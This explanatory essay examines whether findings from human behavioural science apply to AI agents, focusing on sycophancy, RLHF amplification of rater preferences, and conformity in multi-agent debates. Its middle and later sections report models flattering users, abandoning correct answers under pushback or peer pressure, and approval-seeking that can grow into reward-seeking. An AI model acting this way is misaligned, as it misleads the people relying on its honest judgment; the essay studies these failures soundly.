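# The limits of applying human behavioural science to AI agents

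## What does it mean to apply findings about people to AI agents?

The behavioural sciences, chiefly psychology, economics and the study of organisations, explain how people agree, conform, bargain, keep promises and work together. Researchers and software designers now apply findings from these fields to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that pursue a task over several steps. An engineer who has five agents review a design may borrow the rule that committee members write down their opinions before they talk. An economist may expect two purchasing agents to divide a surplus roughly as human traders do. Both assume transfer, meaning that a finding about people also holds for agents. Whether it does depends on what an agent is and on why the finding was true of people.

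### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text, split into words and fragments of words, and computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, producing an answer after some hundreds of rounds. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or fragment in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people.

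At this stage a model only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common in the training text. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers first adjust the weights to make replies like those in sample conversations more likely. Then they have the model produce many answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters' choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, post-training also made the probabilities that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, assigned to its answers a poorer guide to whether those answers were right. Post-training can also encourage sycophancy,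 which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or the task.

The textbook defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model. If a manager wants an agent to book a room, the harness writes a prompt, the text that goes into the model, containing the manager's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a line requesting Tuesday's calendar. The harness recognises the line as a tool call, fetches the calendar, adds it below the earlier text and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a line marking the task as finished. The manager is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. If other agents work on the same job, the harness adds their messages to the prompt too. A colleague's opinion, a tool's result and a note from last week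 all reach the model as text in its prompt.

The same model can behave quite differently in two agents if their harnesses differ. Models that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own, played reasonably once a harness added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to the brain, which makes behaviour possible without determining it. A designer who is told that a model "conforms" therefore also needs to know what harness it was tested in.

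### Stand-ins and subjects

There are two ways to combine behavioural science with language models, and people often confuse them. Some researchers use models as stand-ins for human subjects. They prompt a model to answer a survey as a retired nurse or a first-time voter would, collect a thousand answers in an afternoon, and hope the results predict how a real sample would answer. Other researchers, and most designers, want to know how the agents themselves behave, such as whether they bargain hard, give way or keep agreements. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by scholars from more than a dozen universities, distinguishes the study of AI's own behaviour from the use of AI to study people.

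An agent is judged by how well it does its job, not by how closely it matches people, as a stand-in for them would be. A reviewing agent that contradicted a mistaken majority more readily than people do would therefore be an excellent reviewer, even though it would be a poor stand-in.

A model's ability to predict human behaviour is also limited evidence of how an agent built on it will behave. The model may correctly predict that most people in a meeting would keep quiet, while the agent objects at once. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Models that correctly state another party's belief do not always act accordingly. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, models used as stand-ins for people have also succeeded mostly in controlled conditions, where they give a written reply to a fixed question in a survey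 or one-shot game and there is human data to check it against. Agents in a team respond to messages that other agents have just produced, so errors can compound.

When AI simulates human respondents, the simulated samples often vary less than human samples and cluster around the typical respondent. This makes a pollster's forecast unreliable. It also matters to anyone designing a review team of AI agents, because five agents may offer fewer than five distinct opinions.

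### Behaviour, mechanism and remedy

A team of five people is reviewing the design of a bridge. Four have called it safe. The fifth has found a flaw in the calculations but, after listening to the others, votes with them. In a parallel case with five AI agents, the fifth agent's working notes list the flaw, the harness adds four approving messages to its input, and its final output approves the design. The claim that "the human finding carries over" may mean any of three things, each a stronger claim than the last.

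The most modest claim is that the behaviour is the same: agents, too, change their answers towards that of a group. Conformity is a name for that change whatever its cause, and a tester can measure it by running the fifth agent with and without the four messages. Even when an effect found in people also appears in agents, its size can differ. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) cite their earlier work with shopping agents. They altered prices, ratings and nudges (small changes in the presentation of a choice) on web pages, and the agents were far more sensitive to all of them than human shoppers were. Nudges shifted the agents' choices as they do people's, but by much more, so a designer who set a nudge using human data would overshoot.

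A bolder claim is that the same mechanism, or causal process, produces the behaviour in both people and agents. Psychologists have two main explanations for the engineer's silence: normative influence, where she goes along to win approval or avoid rejection, and informational influence, where she takes four contrary opinions as evidence that she has miscalculated. An agent might give way because the four messages work as evidence in a similar sense, because post-training rewarded agreement, or because four repetitions of "approve" make a fifth more likely to come next in the text, and its vote would look the same in each case.

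Behavioural scientists call it equifinality when different paths lead to the same endpoint. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two negotiators who obtain the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They state the problem formally by letting M be the score a test records and φ the property of interest, here the reason an agent gives way. If two agents A and B can have M(A) = M(B) while φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score does not identify the property, and repeating the test will not help.

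Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence by how directly it examines the model's internal workings. Their example is a child's puzzle in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out, and the child must say where he will look for it. A tester can score the model's answer, but the model may get it right because its training text included published copies of the puzzle. A tester can also train a small classifier to detect where Maxi believes the chocolate is from the model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. The strongest evidence comes from altering the internal belief and checking whether the answer changes with it. The textbook's table of evidence lists no experiments of this kind for agents studied in interaction, so most claims about mechanism in agents rest on behaviour alone.

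The boldest claim in practice is that a remedy that works for people will also work for agents. Committees use secret ballots against normative influence, since nobody can disapprove of a vote they can't see. But an agent that gives way because its prompt contains four approving messages will also give way in a secret ballot. The rule that members write down their opinions before discussion transfers better to agents. If an agent records its verdict before the harness pastes in any messages, those messages cannot have influenced the verdict, whatever makes agents give way. A remedy can therefore work for agents even if the mechanism behind it in people is absent, and it can fail even if agents behave as people do.

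Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, offer a criterion for remedies that leaves mechanism out altogether. A principle H borrowed from organisations counts as constructive for a system S if

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)],

where R measures performance, H₀ is a baseline principle and the average E runs over a set of tasks. This is the right test of whether a remedy worked. It gives no reason to expect that the remedy will work on next year's model or on tasks outside the set, and for that a designer needs some idea of the mechanism.

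### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to expect findings about people to apply to AI agents is that the underlying models are trained on human writing. This text includes meeting minutes, novels, quarrels and letters of apology, and a model that predicts the next line of a meeting's minutes well must have learned something about how people in meetings respond to one another. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, call the result a "fingerprint" of human psychology on systems that have no psychology of their own. Van Duijn and colleagues report that even models with no training on images arrange colour words in a pattern that matches human colour perception. Human raters' preferences then shape the models further in post-training.

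But Guidetti and Ryan's own experiment gives the idea little support. They looked for racial differences in the tone of 378 answers from three OpenAI models and found a small effect, which disappeared when they repeated the analysis on ranks. The label "human-like" also deserves some suspicion in this literature. In a table of findings about individual agents, Zhang and colleagues list a single study by Mozikov and colleagues both as evidence that emotion influences decisions in a human-like way and as evidence that it does not.

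Xian and colleagues argue that findings about people do not transfer directly to AI agents, because agents have no body and develop without human experience or the evolutionary history that shaped human social behaviour. Models also learn differently from children, who come to understand other minds between the ages of about three and seven, with help from pretend play, shared attention and talk about what others want. Models reach similar scores on tests of this understanding almost solely through text, and they need several orders of magnitude more language than children do. Van Duijn and colleagues take this as a sign that similar computations cannot be inferred from equal scores.

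An agent also has no personal stake, whereas the silent engineer may be protecting a promotion. In Xian and colleagues' comparison of firms and agent systems, a contract and a balance of risk and reward set the employee's incentives, while designers specify a reward function for the agent. A wrong action also cannot injure a model, at least for now.

Models that learn from text also tend to be less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable. Later models that reason step by step do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. If social behaviour works in the same way, agents will resemble people most in situations that people have often written about, including the famous experiments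 of social psychology.

Training on human text makes AI agents likely to behave like people, at least in familiar settings. But agents have no body, childhood or personal stake, which is evidence against mechanisms that depend on these, especially fear of rejection. It is much weaker evidence against informational influence, which requires only that a system's output change in response to the evidence in others' answers. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a capacity just because a machine achieves it in a way no human does. Van Duijn and colleagues list this error, anthropocentric bias, alongside the more familiar one of attributing human traits to machines.

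### What human mechanisms take for granted

Many explanations of human behaviour depend on unstated facts about people's circumstances. For example, an engineer who keeps quiet rather than object will see the same colleagues tomorrow. She remembers what happened to the last person who objected, her colleagues will remember her, and each of them learned the trade in a different place.

Even specialists are unsure what makes an AI agent the same individual over time. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five accounts of what the word "I" refers to: the weights, a running instance, the model family, a goal, or a preference. On the weights account, every copy of the weights is the same individual wherever it runs, and any change to them produces a different one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) develops a view that places the individual in the model together with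 the persona it adopts. The main objection is that no memory, belief or intention passes from one conversation to another, so two simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs. A persona may also run on more than one model, since a provider can send hard queries to a larger model and easy ones to a smaller one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses this case.

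A designer doesn't have to settle whether two copies of an agent are the same agent, but does have to decide how information passes between them. If one copy accepts a deadline and a fresh copy does the work, the fresh copy receives the promise only as text that somebody arranged to pass on.

Memory raises the same issue, because the model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function f(x) → ŷ, which estimates an output ŷ from an input x, so anything new since training has to be included in x. The context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, serves as working memory, and the weights hold what the model learned in training. Developers have to build any memory in between. They can retrain the weights on new material, but this is usually too slow during a conversation. They can paste the history into the context window and compress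 it when it grows too long. Or they can give the agent a store outside the model that it reads and writes through tool calls, as MemGPT does.

Such a store resembles a notebook more than human memory. Its owner can copy, edit or wipe it, and a note affects the output only if the agent's software retrieves it and adds it to the model's input. A person who was shouted down in one meeting will carry the experience into the next whether she wants to or not, but an agent whose operator has reset it will start the next meeting in the same state as it started the last, no more timid and having learned nothing.

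Reputation can restrain an agent only if the agent can lose it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a trader that can drop its name. The volume of business that clients entrust to the agent, v(F, M), depends on its reputation's level F (how good the ratings are) and maturity M (how long a record backs them). At each point the agent either serves honestly or takes part of the value in its hands and starts again from a penalised position. Reputation keeps it honest only while the gain from cheating is less than the total loss: the future business that goes with the old reputation, the direct cost of re-entering the market, and any deposit the agent forfeits. A good reputation therefore both restrains and tempts the agent, since more business means more to steal. The restraint weakens where a new identity is cheap and a credible record is quick to rebuild.

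This theory has not been tested by experiment, and it assumes an agent that weighs present gains against future income. A language-model agent may not do this, in which case whoever runs it has to make the calculation. A reputation can also become misleading without any cheating, for example when an operator replaces the model that earned an agent's good reviews. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems for computer networks, such as EigenTrust, assume fairly stable identities and do not address the replacement of an agent's code.

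When four engineers have approved a design, a fifth is impressed because the four have different training. Suppose that each of them misses a given flaw one time in five. If their errors are independent, all four miss it with probability 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Four agents that run on the same model with the same prompt may share blind spots. In the extreme case, they all miss the flaw together one time in five, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single approval. Deferring to the four agents would then be a mistake, even if deferring to four people would be sensible. Real teams of agents fall between these extremes because outputs are partly random and designers can vary the prompts, tools or models.

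### Machines as subjects of behavioural study

The idea of studying machines through their behaviour predates current AI agents. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed it in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019). They wanted to treat machines as actors with their own behavioural patterns, and to study how those patterns change through learning, updates after release and evolution. Later work called "machine psychology" ran psychology experiments on language models. In 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues called for *A new sociology of humans and machines*. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) attributes to them the view that autonomous AI systems take part in social systems rather than merely acting on them from outside.

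In 2025, Zhang and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the model to the agent in its setting. They survey agents that work alone, with one another and with people. They group the findings on single agents using a scheme from social cognitive theory, a psychological account of how people learn. The scheme covers the agent's own attributes, the constraints of its environment, and feedback on what it does. It is a convenient way to organise the results, but their fit with the scheme does not show that agents learn as people do.

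Cherep and colleagues call for tests that reveal an agent's strategy. These tests could reconstruct the strategy from the sequence of actions, change one feature of the environment at a time, or let agents adapt to each other. *AI Behavioral Science* lists other ways in which an AI subject differs from a human one. A single answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. A provider can change the model between two tests without telling anyone. One system can also have several behavioural profiles. For example, after Betley and colleagues trained a model further on one narrow task, its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended.

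The agenda also borrows the method of revealed preference from economics. The researcher has an agent share money, pay into a common pot or play a prisoner's dilemma, then computes which weighting of its own payoff and its partner's best fits its choices. This gives an objective that the agent acts *as if* it had, but only for the situations and prompts in the sample. Such an analysis might find that the fifth reviewer acts as if it gave heavy weight to agreeing with the group. That would help predict the next vote, but it could not distinguish between rewarded agreement, informational influence and mere repetition.

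## Why do models tell people what they want to hear?

An agent that votes with its group may do so because post-training rewarded agreement. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from a simpler setting, in which one model answers one person. Sycophancy in that setting ranges from blunt forms, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects, to mild ones, such as leaving a weakness out of a review. Researchers disagree about how much of this range the term "sycophancy" should cover.

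### What counts as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023 and found no consistent definition. Early papers tested whether a model would give up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Later ones added excessive praise, one-sided selection of facts and reluctance to criticise. The review sorts these behaviours by whether the reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table gives an invented example of each kind, with the number of reviewed papers that cover it. Some papers cover several kinds.

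| What the reply favours | Openly | By implication |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | The model correctly says that 17 × 6 is 102, the user insists on 112, and the model gives way (44 papers) | The user asks how to build on a wrong load figure, and the model helps without mentioning the error (11) |
| An opinion or value | The model declares the user right about a disputed tax (30) | The model lists three arguments for the user's side and none against (16) |
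| The user's abilities or character | The model calls a clumsy poem the work of a rare talent (12) | The model marks the user's essay by a lower standard than it would normally apply (1) |
| The user's feelings | The model tells the user that his fury at a colleague is justified, whatever the colleague did (11) | The model leaves out the criticism most likely to hurt (5) |

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 per cent of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what counted as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveyed deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

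Sycophancy benchmarks measure different behaviours, so they can rank the same model differently. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate users and accept their framing when giving personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Both rankings may be correct, since a model can reject a user's incorrect arithmetic and still tell them that a bad apology is good. Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose work the review describes, found that they could adjust sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately by intervening in a model's internal activity, so a fix for one may not affect the other.

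### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

The usual explanation begins with the scores used in post-training. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the model that learns to imitate their choices, called a reward model, gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict how often raters prefer one answer to the other. In the common Bradley–Terry version,

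P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. When the developer then trains the main model towards high scores, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

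π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)),

where π₀ is the probability before training and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 comparisons out of 100, the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², roughly 7.4, so the model agrees 88 per cent of the time. With β = 20, it agrees 98 per cent of the time.

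The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. If it agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same training at β = 10 would raise this to about 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is close to zero when the original model gives the same answer whatever the user believes. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the original model's answers vary.

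Training can favour correcting people even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine corrections in ten lose narrowly to the agreeing answer, by 45 to 55, but the tenth is so good that raters choose it 99 times in 100. The corrections then have a higher average score than the agreeing answer, because the one large win outweighs the nine narrow losses. The quality of the corrections in the training data can therefore determine whether the model learns to agree more or less.

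### What the evidence supports

Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to raters but are wrong. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves as holding a certain view, and found that models trained on human feedback tended to echo it. They too suspected that the raters' preferences were the cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks, then examined the preferences themselves.

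All five assistants showed the behaviour. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. To see what raters rewarded, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly the size of the preference in the example above.

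Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

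Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this reward model, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced other forms. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must contribute.

Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixture. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, and on the others it made sycophancy rarer. The reward explanation therefore predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls, but for most of these prompts it fell.

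Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrow the explanation further. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In three large sets of human comparisons, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in two of the sets and 52 per cent in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had a fact right.

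The weakness of this preference is a poor argument against the reward explanation, because training can amplify a weak preference. Where the preference appears is a better argument, but a reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may learn to score agreement highly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the data. The results also differ between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

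Models can still learn sycophancy, at least to a small degree, when an AI judge replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria of this sort agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. All 20 values tested had an effect in this direction, but the researchers had searched for values likely to do so, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

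Sycophancy also depends on the prompt, even when the model's weights stay the same. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. An agent whose harness adds notes about its user to every prompt may therefore be more sycophantic than tests of the model alone suggest.

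### How models compare with people

A model's rate of agreement is more informative when compared with a human rate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. A language model classified each reply by whether it explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the number of affirming replies divided by the number that either affirmed or declined to affirm. The rate excludes replies that did neither, which left the median model with only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests in the main set.

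People endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of these requests, and the article reports that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. Its wording suggests a relative difference, which would mean that the models endorsed about 58 per cent of actions. But a chart in the article labels the same figure as a difference from the human 39 per cent, and if that is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87 per cent. Across the whole study, the reported gap was 49 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in the 2025 preprint. The human replies came from advice columnists and the top-voted answers on Reddit, a discussion site, and may have been less kind than what friends would say face to face.

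Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. Models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were selected, so the result measures how often models depart from a clear verdict. In an example reported by the technology site The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such parks are meant to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

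The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They also rated the model's replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. There was no neutral model for comparison, because participants in earlier trials often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the disapproval rather than the endorsement.

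The ratings matter for training because a person with a stake in the answer may reward flattery more than someone without one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. The experiments fit this conjecture, though nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings.

### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

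Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some recent models almost never agreed inappropriately on this test. Without a user profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent, with Claude models near the low end. Adding the profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini.

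Evidence from actual use is less reassuring. Ye and colleagues report an analysis by Anthropic, published in April 2026, of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them overall, in 25 per cent of those about relationships and in 18 per cent of those where the user pushed back. Anthropic says further training on synthetic examples roughly halved the rate on relationships in two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI also reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but tests with the ELEPHANT benchmark still showed a good deal of it in personal advice.

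These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be combined into a single trend. They suggest that developers can greatly reduce the forms of sycophancy they train against, especially giving way on facts. The evidence that sycophancy has fallen in personal advice comes mainly from the developers, and Ye and colleagues call for independent checks.

### Comparison with human ingratiation

In ordinary English, a sycophant insincerely praises people with power or status for his own benefit. A typical example is an employee who praises the director's poor plan because he hopes for a promotion. He does not flatter the porter, and he may lose the director's respect if she realises he is insincere.

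A model that tells people what they want to hear behaves outwardly like a human flatterer, and it shows something that resembles the flatterer's insincerity. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. Every assistant could name the right poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake. In those replies they left out a correct answer they could have given, though whether this counts as insincere depends on whether models have beliefs.

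Power affects flattery differently in models than in people. Raters have a kind of power over a model during training, because their choices change its weights. The user normally has none, but the model flatters the user anyway. This suggests that a model would flatter an intern as readily as a director, unless its training data rewarded deference to rank. A designer who relied on the human pattern might check for flattery only in agents that report to senior staff. The user's manner does make a difference. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

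Human flatterers have a purpose and can stop when they have nothing to gain. Some early writers on AI safety described sycophancy in models as strategic too, but most researchers now leave out motive because their tests cannot observe it. If sycophancy is a habit left by training, telling a model that nobody will rate its answer should change little, while new training or a different prompt should change a lot. If it is strategic, it should fade when the model has reason to think that approval no longer counts. The effects of marking criteria and user profiles fit the habit explanation but don't rule out strategy. Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to seek approval in simple ways could go on to obtain reward in more strategic ways, so sycophancy that starts as a habit may lead to strategic behaviour.

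The risk of losing esteem discourages people from flattery but seems to have little effect on models. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering model more. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person, and flattery raised their trust too. The supposed adviser was a stranger with nothing to gain, so this doesn't show that human flatterers go unpunished. People turn against flattery when they can see the motive or hear the same compliments paid to everyone. A model isn't seeking a promotion, and its users rarely see each other's conversations.

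Sycophancy can still hurt the developer. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was overly flattering. But users object to some forms of sycophancy more than others, and they can only object to what they notice. Complaints should therefore lead developers to fix gushing praise sooner than omitted criticism, which is also among the forms that researchers have studied least.

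## When agents give way to one another, is it conformity of the human kind?

A model receives messages from users and from other agents as text in its prompt, so an agent that has learned to agree with users may also agree with other agents. But sycophancy is only one possible reason for an agent to give way. Psychologists began to distinguish people's reasons for conforming in the 1950s, and their experiments suggest what to look for in agents.

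### Why people go along with a group

Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Students who judged alone made almost no mistakes. In the main experiment, each student sat among people secretly working for Asch, who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The students repeated it about 37 per cent of the time, though roughly one in four never did. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer instead, conformity fell to about a quarter of its usual level.

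Some students said afterwards that they had not wanted to stand out, and others that they had come to doubt their own eyes. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two pressures normative and informational influence, and they varied Asch's experiment to tell them apart. People who answered anonymously from separate booths conformed less than people who sat face to face, but they still conformed. People conformed more when they judged the lines from memory, and much less when they had written down their own answer before learning the others'.

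If answers become private, normative influence should fade, because nobody can disapprove of an answer they do not see. Informational influence should persist, because the others' answers are still equally good evidence. A harder task should strengthen informational influence, because someone who is unsure has more to learn from other people, but there is no clear reason for it to strengthen normative influence.

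A single ally should make people less likely to conform, whether they fear standing out or are treating the group's answer as evidence. If they fear standing out, any ally will help, even one who gives a different wrong answer, but if they are weighing evidence, an ally should help most by supporting the answer they already favour. Asch found that a dissenter made students more independent even when the dissenter was wrong. This fits the fear of standing out, but it could also fit the weighing of evidence, because a divided group is weaker evidence than a united one.

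Agents may also give way simply because their prompt repeats an answer, a reason that has no place in this scheme.

### Debates between agents

In a multi-agent debate, several agents first answer a question separately. The harness then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and prompts it to answer again. After a few rounds, the system takes the most common answer or uses another agent as a judge. Developers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes.

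In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophancy between agents defeats this purpose. They ran debates between two or three agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B or a mix of the two. The questions came from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right. Without a judge, the rate is the share of these debates that do not end with every agent giving the right answer. With a judge, it is the share in which the judge picks a wrong answer.

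Suppose two agents debate 100 questions and start out divided on 16 of them, with one agent right each time. They end up agreeing on the right answer in 6 of these debates and on the wrong answer in 4, and they keep their original answers in the other 6. The collapse rate is (4 + 6)/16, or 62.5 per cent, although an agent gave up a correct answer in only 4 debates. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, two Qwen agents collapsed in 62.7 per cent of such debates on MMLU Pro, and three collapsed in 31.7 per cent.

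The collapse rate alone does not show sycophancy. It counts lasting disagreement as collapse, although neither agent has given way. It also depends on the number of agents. If one of two agents is right and a coin toss decides who gives way, half of the debates will end in error. Three divided agents often start with two right answers, and if they all simply followed the majority, every one of those debates would end with the right answer. The lower rate for three agents therefore does not show that they are less sycophantic.

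An agent may also drop a correct answer because a colleague's argument was persuasive, or because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The prompt in these debates even included an instruction to use the other agents' solutions "as additional advice". To measure sycophancy more directly, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and score how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. On CommonsenseQA, these scores correlated strongly (0.90) with the rate at which agents abandoned correct answers. But GPT-5-mini was checking for agents that changed their answers to match the others, so the two measures partly record the same events.

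Yao and colleagues write in their abstract that sycophancy "yields lower accuracy than single-agent baselines". Their results support this for pairs without a judge, but not in general. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the teams, with the collapse rate in brackets.

| Team | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
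| One Qwen | 66.5 | – | 85.5 | – |
| Two Qwen | 66.6 (62.7) | 71.1 (45.8) | 83.6 (81.7) | 86.7 (41.3) |
| Three Qwen | 72.1 (31.7) | 72.8 (36.4) | 85.6 (43.4) | 86.1 (50.0) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 (27.5) | 74.2 (36.8) | 85.9 (43.3) | 86.7 (59.1) |

Across all model combinations, pairs without a judge did worse than their better model working alone in five of six results. Three-agent teams did better in 14 of 16, though sometimes only slightly. On CommonsenseQA with a judge, two teams were equally accurate despite collapse rates of 41 and 59 per cent. Teams initially disagree on different questions, and on different numbers of questions, so a higher collapse rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers overall.

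Comparing a debate with a single agent favours the debate, however, because the single agent answers once, while three agents debating for five rounds produce at least 15 answers. A fairer comparison would give the agents the same number of attempts without letting them communicate.

### Peer influence or second thoughts

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared teams of ten agents, each team built on one small model from Alibaba, Meta or Mistral. Some teams debated for three rounds. In others, each agent reconsidered only its own answer for the same number of rounds. In a further condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. The researchers call this text "noise", but it is coherent and may have helped agents by showing them useful steps of arithmetic.

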